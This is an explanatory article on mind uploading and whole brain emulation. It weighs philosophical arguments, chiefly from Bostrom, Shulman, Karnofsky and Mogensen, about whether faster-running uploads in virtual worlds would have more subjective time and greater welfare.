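# Uploaded minds in virtual worlds: could they experience more, and faster, than humans, and would their lives be better for it?

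## What uploads, virtual worlds, speed, lag and bandwidth are

Mind uploading is a hypothetical process that would copy a person's brain into a computer and run the copy there. The copy, called an emulation, is a computer model detailed enough to reproduce how that person's brain functions. The upload is the person, if any, whose mind the emulation runs. An upload would either live in a virtual world, a computed environment that supplies its sensations and responds to its actions, or control a robot body in the ordinary world. Because electronic parts switch far faster than nerve cells, some philosophers and futurists expect uploads to think and feel thousands of times faster than people, and some of them conclude that such minds could get far more out of life.

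The idea took its modern form in *Mind Children* (1988), a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes a transferred mind with a control labelled "speed" that its owner could turn up a thousandfold. *If Uploads Come First*, by the economist Hanson (1994), analysed what would happen to wages, population and values once people could copy such minds. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) presented an engineering roadmap for the idea. It followed a workshop in Oxford with specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing.

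### From a brain to a running emulation

The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where one machine can mimic another by reproducing its low-level workings. For Sandberg and Bostrom, a simulation need only match outward results, while an emulation must also match the internal causal process that produces them. In their formal version, x(t) is the state of a brain at time t, which changes by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where I is the input, and the output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model with its own update rule F simulates the brain if, from nearly the same starting state and with the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, a one-to-one mapping from the brain's states to the model's states turns f into F. Real brains probably contain chaotic dynamics, so even an excellent copy would drift away from its original. Sandberg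 and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the copy does something the original might have done.

According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a language model trained on a person's diary may convincingly copy the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

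Making an emulation starts with a scan. Most proposals begin with a dead, chemically fixed brain, which machines would cut into very thin slices and image with electron microscopes. The consensus at the Oxford workshop was that this would take a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, since the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less. Zanichelli and colleagues would also record the activity of living brains before the slicing stage, because a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how the neurons behave. Moravec instead imagined a robot surgeon operating on a conscious patient. The robot models the top layer of the brain, lets the patient switch back and forth between the tissue and its model, removes the tissue once the patient notices no difference, and moves down to the next layer.

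Next, software builds the model. It traces each neuron through the stack of images, finds the connections between neurons (synapses), sorts the cells into types and estimates the numbers that govern how each part responds. The model is a vast inventory of parts, with rules for how each part's state changes from moment to moment. Nobody has to understand how the whole produces thought. Hanson compares this to moving a program onto a new kind of computer, which a programmer can do by knowing the language the program is written in, without understanding the program itself.

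The modellers need a level of detail below which anything finer makes no functional difference. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and accept that whole brain emulation is infeasible if brains lack it. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that the right level lay between the firing of individual neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside them.

A computer then runs the model by applying the update rules over and over. The brain model also needs something to perceive and act on. In a fully virtual set-up, it sends motor signals to a body simulator, which turns them into movements. An environment simulator then works out what those movements change and returns what the eyes, ears and skin would pick up. A robot can replace both simulators. Some such connection is nearly essential for a human mind. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that people deprived of sensation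 or movement show intellectual and perceptual deficits within days. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), Moravec mentions hallucinations after twelve hours in a sensory deprivation tank.

No one has uploaded a human brain or anything near it. After several online demonstrations built on a fruit fly's wiring map, Mineault (2026) reminded readers in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies".

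An emulation could also succeed to different degrees. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between a model that shows the characteristic activity of one particular brain, one that also has the same subjective mental states, and one that continues the original person. Observers could test the emulation's behaviour. In the best case, people who knew the original person would be unable to tell the emulation's answers from hers. Experience and personal identity are harder to test, and the roadmap leaves them aside.

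### Speed and time

Wall-clock time is time as an ordinary clock beside the hardware measures it; philosophers also call it objective duration. Emulated time is the time that passes inside the brain model. The model advances in small steps, each standing for a fixed sliver of brain activity, and the computer may need more or less than that sliver of time to work the step out. The speed factor, k, gives the ratio:

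k = emulated seconds ÷ wall-clock seconds

At k = 1 an emulation runs at the speed of a living brain, and at k = 0.1 it runs ten times slower. Sandberg and Bostrom expect early emulations to be slow if computing power is the bottleneck. At k = 1,000, an emulation would live eighty years in about 29 days. If it had to wait an hour for somebody outside to finish a meeting, it would experience a wait of about six weeks. Moravec's later essay describes a year of thinking in one second, which puts k at around 32 million.

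Subjective time is how much time a mind lives through from its own standpoint. The arithmetic above does not settle how much of it the upload gets. According to Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, so running the same computation in half the time yields the same quantity and quality of experience. If they are right, the upload has lived through eighty years. But this is a claim about minds that does not follow from the definition of k. Someone could accept every figure above and still hold that the upload had 29 days of experience in which a great deal happened.

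"Subjective duration" is ambiguous. In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen distinguishes judged duration, a belief about how long an experience lasted, from felt duration, how long the experience feels while it is happening. Suppose someone is in pain for six minutes but believes, both then and ever after, that it lasted five. Her mistaken belief makes her no better off. So if subjective duration affects how bad a pain is, felt duration must be the kind that matters.

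Felt duration is hard to apply to a fast mind, though, because nothing has to feel fast to it. An upload at k = 1,000, in a virtual world that also runs at k = 1,000, sees rain fall at the usual rate. Moravec also noticed that when a mind and its surroundings speed up together, there is at first glance no subjective effect. Mogensen proposes comparing felt duration across kinds of mind by finding the psychological variables whose changes make time drag or fly for one person, then asking whether their normal values differ between those kinds of mind.

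### A faster mind, a mind with less lag, a mind that takes in more

Raising k makes a mind faster. Making its experience more immediate is a separate improvement, and so is making it richer. An upload could have any one of the three without the others.

Lag is the delay between an event and the experience of it, or between an action and its visible effect. Suppose a signal takes 50 milliseconds of emulated time to travel from an upload's eye to the brain areas that recognise a face. At k = 1,000, the computer simulates this in a twentieth of a millisecond of wall-clock time. Everything else in the upload's life also runs a thousand times faster, so the delay is still 50 milliseconds by the upload's own clock. Shortening it would mean altering the brain model itself. Delays outside the emulation grow longer for the upload. A reply that takes a tenth of a second to arrive from a distant city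 reaches the upload after 100 emulated seconds. Hanson wrote in 1994 that communication delays would make the Earth feel bigger to fast uploads and that their computers would seem slower.

Bandwidth of experience is how much distinguishable content a mind experiences per unit of time, so it depends on which clock measures the time. At k = 1,000, an upload experiences a thousand times as much content per wall-clock second, if its experience keeps pace with the computation. Per emulated second, it experiences the same amount as before. It sees no more of the room at a glance and follows no more conversations at once than it did as a human. In their list of ways experience can vary, Bostrom and Shulman likewise put duration under quantity and scope of awareness under quality. Their example of a difference in scope is a fully alert human and a drowsy mouse.

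Sending more data to the senses does not necessarily widen experience. By Moravec's figures, the human retina has about 100 million light-detecting cells but only about a million fibres leading out of it, so the eye condenses its signal heavily before the brain receives anything. A virtual world with finer pictures might therefore leave an upload's experience unchanged.

### The claims in dispute

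The full case for long, rich, happy lives in fast virtual worlds rests on five claims.

1. Emulations can run fast. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, think it likely that digital minds with humanlike capabilities could think at least thousands of times faster than humans, given enough hardware, because computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. Whether a model of a whole brain could come close to that is an engineering question.

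2. Experience survives the move and keeps pace. A mind's substrate is the physical material it runs on, such as neurons or silicon. Bostrom and Shulman hold that the right computation would be conscious on either, a view that other philosophers reject. The claim has a second half, which is easy to miss: an emulation might be conscious at k = 1 and yet not have a thousand times as much experience per day at k = 1,000.

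3. Lag falls and bandwidth rises. Neither follows from speed, so this claim needs evidence of its own.

4. Subjective time counts for welfare. Someone who holds this thinks that a pleasure or a pain matters in proportion to how long it lasts for the one who has it, whatever the clock on the wall shows.

5. The resulting life is good. Eighty years can contain friendship and discovery, or boredom and forced labour.

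The fourth claim has the largest effect on how much pleasure or misery an upload's life contains. If h is the average pleasantness of an upload's experience per unit of time and D is how long the experience lasts, a simple tally of its pleasure is h × D. Setting D to eighty years instead of 29 days multiplies the total by 1,000, which is k. The same factor multiplies misery when h is negative, so anyone who accepts the fourth claim has more reason to worry about the fifth. The third claim is less essential, because without it an upload could still have eighty years of ordinary human experience in 29 days.

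People also disagree about whether an upload would be the same person as the human who was scanned, a question that matters mostly to someone considering the procedure. Bostrom and Shulman hold that being emulated can count as surviving, much as waking from a coma does. Even if they are wrong, the upload may still be someone whose life can go well or badly.

### Theories of welfare

Whether a life is good for the one who lives it depends on what welfare is, and philosophers have three standard theories.

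- Hedonism holds that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain, so that only valenced experience, experience that feels good or bad, counts.
- Desire theories (also called preference theories) hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person's desires are satisfied.
- Objective-list theories hold that certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement, improve a life in a way that does not depend wholly on the person's own feelings and attitudes.

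These theories depend on different parts of the case. A hedonist needs the claim that emulations have experiences. A desire theorist perhaps doesn't, since, as Shulman and Bostrom point out, one can explain a system's behaviour by its preferences without first deciding whether it is conscious. But welfare then seems too easy to produce. Engineers could build a mind whose only desire was that at least fourteen stars exist, and that desire would already be satisfied. Some desire theorists respond by counting only reasonable desires, or desires that the person endorses on reflection. On an objective list theory, a fast life gains from what it has room for, such as a friendship that deepens over decades, and it is less obvious that each extra hour of emulated time adds anything in itself. Mogensen assumes no particular theory, but he works mainly with pain, since pleasant and unpleasant experiences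 seem especially likely to matter because of how they feel, including how long they seem to last.

Shulman and Bostrom coined the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into its own well-being. It replaces the philosopher Robert Nozick's ruder term "utility monster", a creature that gains more from any sacrifice others make for it than they lose. A digital mind could become a super-beneficiary by spending its money on faster hardware, which could buy it far more subjective years per dollar than a human can get. Cheap copying, a low cost of living or being built for more intense pleasure could also make it one, even without extra speed.

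## The case that uploads could live longer and fuller lives

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe an upload that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and watches the ordinary world through a video camera. Each second in the ordinary world gives the upload about 17 minutes of subjective time, so if somebody drops a coffee mug, the upload can finish its newspaper and write some emails before the mug reaches the floor.

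Bostrom and Yudkowsky then ask whether ethics should count wall-clock time or subjective time. If a court sentenced this upload to four years in prison, four years of wall-clock time would be 4,000 years for the prisoner, while four years of subjective time would pass in about 35 hours. If the upload and a human were both in pain and a doctor had to choose whom to help first, each second of delay would give the upload another 17 minutes of pain. Familiar moral rules don't settle these cases, because the two kinds of duration have never differed much in humans. Bostrom and Yudkowsky "formulate (but do not argue for)" a Principle of Subjective Rate of Time, which holds that whenever the duration of an experience matters in itself, its subjective duration is what counts.

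It is one premise in a longer argument. Put together, the writings of its advocates give the following case:

1. A sufficiently faithful emulation of a human brain would be conscious, and a person could survive by becoming one.
2. Computers could run such an emulation thousands of times faster than a brain, and perhaps millions.
3. An emulation that runs k times faster has k times as much experience in the same wall-clock time.
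4. Where the duration of an experience matters, its subjective duration is what counts.
5. The upload's mind and surroundings could make each of its hours at least as good as a human hour, and perhaps much better.

A person could therefore get far more well-being out of a calendar year as an upload than as a biological human.

Most advocates assume, with little argument, that emulations would be conscious. Bostrom and Shulman include this among propositions they put forward "very tentatively". Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*, by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives a short argument for it. Karnofsky imagines replacing one neuron in his brain with an electronic device that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, then replacing the next, until no neurons remain. His behaviour would never change. If he noticed his experience fading, he might remark on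 it, which would change his behaviour, so he concludes that he would notice nothing. This shows that he would never report losing consciousness, which is a little weaker than showing that he would stay conscious.

### Counting time by the upload's clock

Bostrom argues in *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* (2006) for the principle that he and Yudkowsky later left undefended. He uses "subjective time" to mean the amount of "experience-time" that has passed, and he takes this to be proportional to the speed of the computer that runs the mind. He distinguishes it from how long a person believes something lasted. He also distinguishes it from how long something feels, at least in any straightforward sense: if time flies when people are happy, that is no reason to discount what they want while they are happy. Mogensen, a critic of the claim that speed adds welfare, thinks felt duration is the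 quantity that could matter.

Bostrom divides a person's conscious life into brief segments called point-individuals, which he sets at one subjective minute each for convenience. In an hour of wall-clock time, a waking human goes through 60 of them, and an upload with a speedup of k = 1,000 goes through 60,000.

Bostrom argues that the weight of an upload's desires should depend on time as the upload experiences it, rather than on wall-clock time. When someone pauses the computer running an upload, the upload's state stays in memory but nothing happens in its mind. If wall-clock time gave weight to its desires, the upload could make any of them as weighty as it liked by staying paused for long enough. That seems absurd, so paused time should count for nothing. But a slow upload, he adds, is equivalent to a fast upload that pauses between every tick of the computer's clock, and those pauses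 should count for nothing too. Only the ticks should count, and a fast upload has more of them per hour, so an hour of its life carries more weight in proportion to its speed.

He gives a version without computers. Suppose you want it to be ethically important that you become king, and you fall into a dreamless sleep for many millennia. If desires were weighted by wall-clock time, yours would eventually outweigh everyone else's wish not to be ruled by you, even though you were unconscious throughout.

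The sleeping king is a good reason to deny that only wall-clock time counts. Extending the point from a long pause to the gaps between clock ticks is harder to justify. A mind that stops for an hour is clearly unconscious for that hour. It is less clear that a slow upload is unconscious between ticks, since a single experience might stretch across many small gaps. If so, the slow upload has one long experience where the fast one has a short one, and the proportionality doesn't follow.

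Subjective time in Bostrom's sense depends on the brain's activity, not on how many thoughts a person has. Someone who meditates on one unchanging idea for an hour still lives through an hour, because her neurons are busy throughout. Someone on amphetamines may have more thoughts in an hour without living through any more time, if he merely spends less time on each. An upload on faster hardware would live through more subjective time per hour, because every process in its brain model speeds up together.

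Jeremy Bentham held that a pleasure is twice as good if it lasts twice as long and is otherwise the same. Bostrom argues that the weight of a desire is likewise proportional, other things equal, to its subjective duration. In his example, Alice and Bob each live for two hours, and after they die you must paint a wall that neither will ever see. Alice wanted it yellow for her whole life, while Bob wanted it blue for his first hour and green for his second. All three desires were equally strong. Yellow and blue would each satisfy one desire, but yellow gives Alice everything she wanted over her life, while blue gives Bob only half of what he wanted over his. If the two of them matter equally, yellow is better. Counting each minute of life as a point-individual with one vote, yellow gets 120 votes and the other colours get 60 each. Bostrom assumes that satisfying desires has ethical weight,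 and says that defending this assumption isn't his purpose.

### Speed as a gain for someone who already exists

People expect uploads to run thousands or millions of times faster than humans because they compare the speed of the brain's parts with that of computer hardware or with physical limits. The fastest neurons fire about 1,000 times per second, and the fastest nerve fibres carry signals at 150 metres per second, roughly a half-millionth of the speed of light. Bostrom and Yudkowsky infer that it should be physically possible to build a brain that computes a million times faster than a human one without shrinking it or rewriting its software. Such a brain would get through a subjective year in 31 seconds. Shulman and Bostrom make a similar comparison with computer clocks, provided the mind has enough hardware. These comparisons give an upper range for what physics may allow, but they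 don't show how many clock ticks one step of a whole-brain model would take.

According to Bostrom and Shulman, running a mind faster increases the quantity of its experience by lengthening its subjective duration (D = k × t, where k is the speedup and t is wall-clock time). The quantity could also grow if there were more subjects, or if one subject had the same experience many times. Bostrom and Shulman propose that two runs of the same program contain twice as much experience as one, even if the runs are identical. They also raise more exotic possibilities, such as that a computer might produce more experience if it carries out the underlying computation more robustly and unambiguously.

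By this accounting, a thousand uploads at human speed have as much experience in a year as one upload at k = 1,000. But the fast upload is one person with a very long life, while the thousand may be a thousand people, most of them newly created. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether an exact copy is a new person or another instance of the old one.

That difference matters a great deal on person-affecting views, which the philosopher Jan Narveson summed up in the slogan that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". Someone who accepts this sees no reason to fill a computer with new, happy minds. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that faster hardware can benefit a slow-running mind that already exists. If more life is good for the person who lives it, a speed-up is good for that person in the way that a cure for a fatal disease is.

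Biological humans would gain from this only if they survived the scan, which Bostrom and Shulman think they could. If they are wrong, the upload's speed would not benefit the person who was scanned. An upload that already exists would still gain from moving from k = 1 to k = 1,000, so even sceptics about survival have to consider the argument once the first uploads are running.

The desire theory gives a further reason to favour existing people. A person at forty usually wants things to go well for herself at sixty, so satisfying her desires at sixty also satisfies some that she had at forty. Bostrom infers that, other things equal, giving an existing person extra years is better than creating a new person who lives for that many years, because the new person has no earlier self whose desires those years would satisfy.

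An upload with money could buy more speed at a fairly steady price. Shulman and Bostrom, citing Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*, expect that doubling the speed would take nearly double the hardware, until the speed approaches the limits of the technology.

### Pleasures without human limits

Running an upload faster gives it more hours of experience in the same amount of time, whether those hours are good or bad. Shulman and Bostrom list nine paths to superhuman welfare. Some, such as cheap copying, would let a given sum of money support more minds, while others would improve the experience of each mind.

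One of these is hedonic skew, the balance of time between pleasure and pain. Human psychology evolved to help our ancestors reproduce rather than to make them happy, so our pleasures are limited. Food is less enjoyable right after a meal. The pleasure of high status is scarce because not everybody can outrank everybody else. Boredom and tolerance make lasting pleasures less enjoyable over time. An engineered mind could do without these limits and spend much more of its time in pleasant states that humans reach only briefly.

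A wider hedonic range is a more speculative way that uploads could live fuller lives. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that some minds could feel stronger pleasures than any human brain can produce, and they offer an evolutionary argument for this.

- Stronger pleasures and pains produce stronger efforts to get or avoid something.
- Natural selection should tune those efforts to the amount of reproduction at stake per second.
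- An animal can lose all its future offspring in moments, by staying in a fire. It cannot gain as much in moments, since starving takes weeks and a minute of mating produces few children on average.
- Selection may therefore have made the worst pains more intense, second for second, than the best pleasures.

An animal can lose far more offspring in a minute than it can gain. Suppose an animal would otherwise have four more offspring, but a fire will kill it in one minute. It stands to lose all four. If a minute of mating has a one in twenty chance of producing one offspring, the animal stands to gain 0.05 on average, so eighty times as much is at stake in the fire. The designer of a digital mind would face no comparable constraint and could make its best experiences as good as the worst torments are bad.

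The argument assumes that intensity of feeling goes with strength of motivation, an assumption Shulman and Bostrom qualify with "insofar as". It offers a reason why humans might lack such pleasures, but no evidence that anyone could create them. Still, it is a plausible explanation of an imbalance most people recognise, and it makes human pleasure seem unlikely to be the upper limit.

A mind without pain might still be able to avoid dangers such as fire. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed that minds could run on "gradients of bliss", in which a drop from great pleasure to mild pleasure would warn them of harm, as pain does now. Bostrom (2008) takes up this idea in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*. He suggests that an experience that would overwhelm a human might be merely "spicy" to a differently built mind, which could still respond sensibly to its surroundings.

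These benefits are less clearly available to uploads than to minds that engineers design from scratch. Shulman and Bostrom say only that some of them could be "at least partially available" to uploaded humans. An upload starts with a human brain's boredom, tolerance and capacity for pain. Shulman and Bostrom see two obstacles to changing these in biological humans. Brain surgery is difficult, and a change radical enough to remove human limits on pleasure might also destroy the person, or things about her that she values. Editing software may be easier than surgery, which would remove the first obstacle but not the second. Karnofsky also notes, in *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, that engineers might be able to run somebody's brain without knowing which alterations would produce a given change of personality. In that case, uploads would benefit first from speed and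 from their surroundings, and only later, if at all, from redesigned pleasures.

### Friendship, achievement and larger minds

A life can also contain more of the goods that objective-list theories recognise. Shulman and Bostrom break friendship into loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history, and suppose that digital minds could have more and deeper friendships over much longer periods. For achievement, they use an account by the philosophers Thomas Hurka and John Tasioulas, in which the best achievements meet challenging goals through plans that divide into ever more intricate sub-plans. A mind whose motivation never flagged could carry out plans too elaborate for any human. They also list moral virtue, since a designed mind could begin life with perfect motivation and never do anything wrong. This would not apply to an upload, which begins as a copy of somebody with a past.

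Running faster would give uploads more time for these goods, but not necessarily the ability to attain them. Bostrom and Yudkowsky quote the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wondered whether a greatly accelerated dog would arrive at a single human insight after a thousand years of "doggy living". Similarly, a human mind that was sped up but otherwise unchanged might study mathematics for centuries and never grasp what a better mind would understand in an afternoon.

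So the case for fuller lives, as opposed to longer ones, depends on better minds as well as faster ones. Bostrom argues in a 2008 essay that such minds would be worth having. He defines a posthuman as a being with at least one general capacity far beyond what any current human can reach without new technology. The capacities he considers are healthspan (remaining healthy and active), cognition and emotion. He claims that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be good for most current humans to become posthuman. He doesn't claim that all posthuman lives would be good, and he sets aside cost, risk and the effects on society.

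Bostrom describes someone whose first improvements are modest. Her memory is sharper and she hears structure in music that she used to miss. By her 170th birthday she has invented new art forms, and she talks with her friends in a language that can express feelings unenhanced humans can't have. He compares readers who find this empty to a child who hears adults talk about romantic love. The child doesn't understand why love matters, but the adults are still right that it does.

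Bostrom offers something closer to evidence for cognition. He observes that people with a gift for music are usually at least as eager to improve it as people without one. Extra musical ability does not seem to matter less to people who already have a lot of it, as extra money does. If the people who know the most about an ability value each improvement within the human range, it would be strange for improvements to stop being valuable exactly at the limit of that range. Bostrom says that the observation is anecdotal and that the causation could run the other way, since people may become good at music because they already cared about it more.

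Shulman and Bostrom also consider how a mind's size might affect its welfare. Suppose that a mind costing c to run has welfare proportional to c^a. A budget B pays for B ÷ c minds, and their total welfare is proportional to B × c^(a−1). This total is greatest with vast numbers of tiny minds if a is less than 1, and with a few giant ones if a is greater than 1. Human-sized minds would be the best use of the money only if the relationship changed at about our size, which Shulman and Bostrom find a suspicious coincidence. Nobody knows what a is, or whether one number could describe the relationship.

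They add that much of the human brain may contribute little to how aware a person is. Much of the cortex processes fine visual detail, yet people who are totally blind seem just as aware as people with perfect sight. An upload might therefore need less hardware if it skipped some of that processing. But if losing sight doesn't make a person less aware, adding detail to a virtual landscape may not make an upload more aware, which weakens the simplest version of the hope for richer experience. Psychologists can measure how much a human mind can take in at once.

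### Surroundings made to order

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021), Karnofsky focuses more on the world an upload lives in than on redesigning its mind. His "digital people" are mostly uploads much like us. He credits Hanson's *The Age of Em* with inspiring much of his essay, although he finds the book too specific in many places and doesn't expect a real world of uploads to resemble the one it describes.

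Karnofsky sees the history of technology as a gradual gain in control over our surroundings, and virtual worlds as close to the end point of that process. Today someone with cancer suffers even if everyone in the world would prefer that she didn't. In a virtual world, disease and hunger would happen only if somebody arranged for them. Programmers could make physical violence impossible by preventing one person's actions from sending another the signals that correspond to a punch. An upload would still need money to pay for computing.

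His two sketches portray this in everyday life. Alice, who has recently been uploaded, tells a friend over a video call that she woke up after the procedure on a beautiful mountainside with her chronic back pain gone. She is a few inches taller and eats only for pleasure. She can change bodies whenever she likes, and intends to try being a basketball player. When her friend points out that she can't hug ordinary people any more, she compares it to having moved to another country.

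A less obvious benefit is that people could use copies of themselves to test ways of living. Someone who wonders whether meditation would make her happier could have a copy of herself practice it for several years, at high speed, and then ask the copy how it went. Karnofsky thinks comparing copies in this way would teach people far more about how to live than today's social science can. It would give long-lived people a way to find out how to use all that time, though it depends on treating the copies decently.

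Alice's life is pleasant partly because other people live as she does. Karnofsky imagines friends and relatives going digital one after another, some because their employers need them to keep up with digital colleagues. He also describes communities of retired uploads that run very slowly to save money. The members hardly notice, because everyone they meet runs at the same speed.

All of this assumes that the upload, or someone who cares about it, is in control. Anyone else with the same control would have almost unlimited power over a person, and Karnofsky concludes that a world of digital people could be "very good or very bad". In the good version described in the *Digital People FAQ*, the law would guarantee each new upload a prepaid contract to keep its server running for decades, forbid significant changes to its world without its consent, and let it ask at any time to stop existing.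 People who stay biological would need protection as well. Bostrom and Shulman point out that if wars, revolutions and confiscations happened as often per subjective year of digital minds as they have per year of human history, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them to reach a normal age.

### Whether people would want so much more life

Premise 4 concerns how to measure the benefit of extra life, so it matters little for anyone who would not benefit from it. To address doubts about whether people would benefit, Bostrom cites evidence about how they value the years they have.

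People may want long lives more than some survey answers suggest. When one survey asked people how long they would like to live, given their own expectations of old age, only 27 per cent chose 100 or more. But later in the survey, 64 per cent said it would be worth being careful about diet, exercise, alcohol and stress to reach 100. It is odd for more people to want a long life when it comes with restrictions. Bostrom suspects that the first question prompts people to sound at peace with death, while the second sounds like a practical choice.

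He gives more weight to people who are already old, since they know what another year at that age is like. Researchers asked 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 how much time they would give up in exchange for excellent health. About 41 per cent would give up none, and another 28 per cent at most one month out of twelve. The patients would give up much less time than their relatives and other surrogates had guessed. In a survey of 60,000 adults in 40 countries, satisfaction with life rose slightly between people's twenties and their eighties.

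These findings are good evidence that people underestimate how much they will value life when they are old. But they cover ages only up to 98, and nobody has lived long enough to tell us whether people would still value life at 900. Bostrom's most useful reply is that a long healthspan is an option. Someone with the capacity to live for a thousand years can stop at eighty, so having it does her little harm if the later years turn out to be tedious.

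### One calendar year for a human and an upload

The size of the claimed benefit depends on the theory of welfare. In one calendar year, a human lives through one year, while an upload at k = 1,000 lives through a thousand if its experience keeps pace.

For hedonism, suppose that half of a typical human's waking time is pleasant (+1), three-tenths is neutral (0) and one-fifth is unpleasant (−1). The average is 0.3, so the human's year is worth 0.3 units. For desire theories, suppose that each of them holds a single desire all year, that it comes true, and that the human's score is 1. For objective lists, suppose that the one good is mastery of a difficult discipline, which takes ten years of study. All these numbers are invented, and units in different rows can't be compared.

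| Theory of welfare | Human | Upload | Premises behind the upload's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism, upload's moods unchanged | 0.3 | 300 | Emulations are conscious (1), run this fast (2) and have experience that keeps pace (3); subjective time counts (4); virtual days are as pleasant as human ones (5) |
| Hedonism, unpleasant time made neutral | 0.3 | 500 | The same, plus a better hedonic skew (5) |
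| Hedonism, pleasures also twice as strong | 0.3 | 1,000 | The same, plus a wider hedonic range (5) |
| Desire theory, weight proportional to subjective duration | 1 | 1,000 | Consciousness (1), speed (2), experience that keeps pace (3), subjective time (4) |
| Desire theory, each satisfied desire counts once | 1 | 1 | None; speed adds nothing to one desire |
| Objective list, disciplines mastered | 0.1 | 100 | Speed (2), and a mind that goes on learning (5) |

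In the hedonist rows, nearly all of the upload's advantage comes from speed. If wall-clock time were what counted, contrary to premise 4, the three figures would fall to 0.3, 0.5 and 1. The highest would still be more than three times the human's score, so an advocate could still make a more modest case for virtual life. Without premise 1, all three figures would be zero.

The desire theorist's thousandfold gain comes from Bostrom's rule that a desire counts in proportion to how long, in subjective time, someone holds it. If one upload running a thousand times as fast as a human wants a wall yellow for a calendar year and 999 humans want it blue, yellow wins. The rule also makes consciousness matter, which desire theories had seemed to avoid. On Bostrom's account subjective time doesn't pass for the unconscious, so an unconscious emulation's desires would have no weight. A desire theorist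 can avoid both results by counting each satisfied desire once. Then the fast upload gains only by wanting more things and getting them. Bostrom objects that people would then gain by changing their minds about the wall.

The objective-list figure depends least on how one measures time. If an upload masters a hundred disciplines in a calendar year, it has mastered them whether that year contained a thousand years of experience or only one. Someone who rejects premise 4 could still think that the upload had achieved much more than the human. But the figure depends on the upload's memory and curiosity lasting for a thousand years, and on the hundredth discipline being worth as much to it as the first. Some goods wouldn't multiply at all. If the upload has a biological daughter, she grows one year older while it lives through a thousand, and it gets to know her no better than any other parent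 would in that year.

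## The view that running faster adds no welfare

Suppose an upload at k = 1,000 has a headache that lasts an hour by the clock. If subjective time counts, the headache is as bad as a human headache of about six weeks. Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks nobody has given a good reason to believe this. His paper *Welfare and Felt Duration* (*Noûs*, 2025) disputes the claim that when two pains are equally intense and equally long by the clock, the one that feels longer is worse. He expects the same to hold for pleasures. If he is right, most of the hedonist's thousandfold gain from uploading disappears, even if emulations are fully conscious.

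Mogensen argues that felt length seems important only until we specify what it is. He takes the two most attractive theories of what makes time feel long and asks whether a person in pain would have any reason to care about what each theory describes.

### When time drags

Mogensen's argument concerns felt duration, which some psychological evidence suggests is separate from judged duration. In studies by Droit-Volet and Wearden that Mogensen cites, people's reports of how quickly time passed were unrelated to their estimates of how long sounds of up to half a minute lasted. For longer periods, the two were related.

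The reports are a poor measure of how time feels as it passes, though. Wearden and colleagues think that people who say time flew have often only looked at a clock, found it later than they expected, and inferred that time went fast. These people may have felt nothing unusual at the time.

Counting felt duration would change how we value ordinary human lives. Pain makes time drag, and people in a good mood tend to report that it passes quickly. Some philosophers, such as Jamie Mayerfeld, hold that an hour of intense suffering outweighs an hour of equally intense happiness. Mogensen points out that the hour of suffering feels longer, which would explain an asymmetry that can look like a brute fact.

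The same fact is awkward for anyone hoping for blissful uploads, because if experiences count according to how long they feel, a happy upload's years feel shorter and count for less. Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020), a blog post defending subjective duration, accepts this implication and says it supports pessimism about life in general.

Bostrom avoids the problem because subjective time, as he uses the term, doesn't depend on how time feels. But he then can't use the feeling of length to explain why subjective time matters, so he needs other arguments, such as the one about paused uploads. The two views to test are therefore that felt length matters, and that the amount of mental processing matters whether or not anyone feels the difference.

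### Animals with faster eyes

We can't ask an upload how long a second feels, but some animals may experience time at a different speed from us. Much of the evidence comes from the flicker-fusion rate, the rate at which a flashing light starts to look continuous. The figures below come from Mogensen's paper, except for the turtle's, which comes from *Why I’m skeptical about using subjective time experience to assign moral weights*, a summary he posted online.

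| Animal | Flicker-fusion rate (Hz) | Relative to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Leatherback turtle | 15 | 0.25 |
| Human | about 60 | 1 |
| Pied flycatcher (a small bird) | 146 | 2.4 |
| Honeybees, dragonflies and flies | 200–350 | 3.3–5.8 |

Reaction times show a similar pattern. An assassin fly's nervous system needs 6 to 9 milliseconds to process an image and prepare an action, while human photoreceptors take 30 to 60 milliseconds just to begin signalling the brain.

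Jason Schukraft, who studied the question for the research group Rethink Priorities, estimated a 70 per cent chance that there are morally relevant differences between animals in the rate of subjective experience. Mogensen puts the chance between 10 and 30 per cent, though he doesn't think his view is very stable. His figure is lower because he doubts that differences in rate matter morally, not because he is more doubtful than Schukraft that they exist.

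A high flicker-fusion rate shows that an animal can separate events that blur together for us, but not necessarily that a second feels longer to it. *Subjective Duration* (Lee 2013) gives a reason to doubt that it would. Human hearing separates events much more finely than human vision does, yet time doesn't seem to pass more slowly in what we hear than in what we see. Closing your eyes also cuts off a lot of information without making time seem to speed up.

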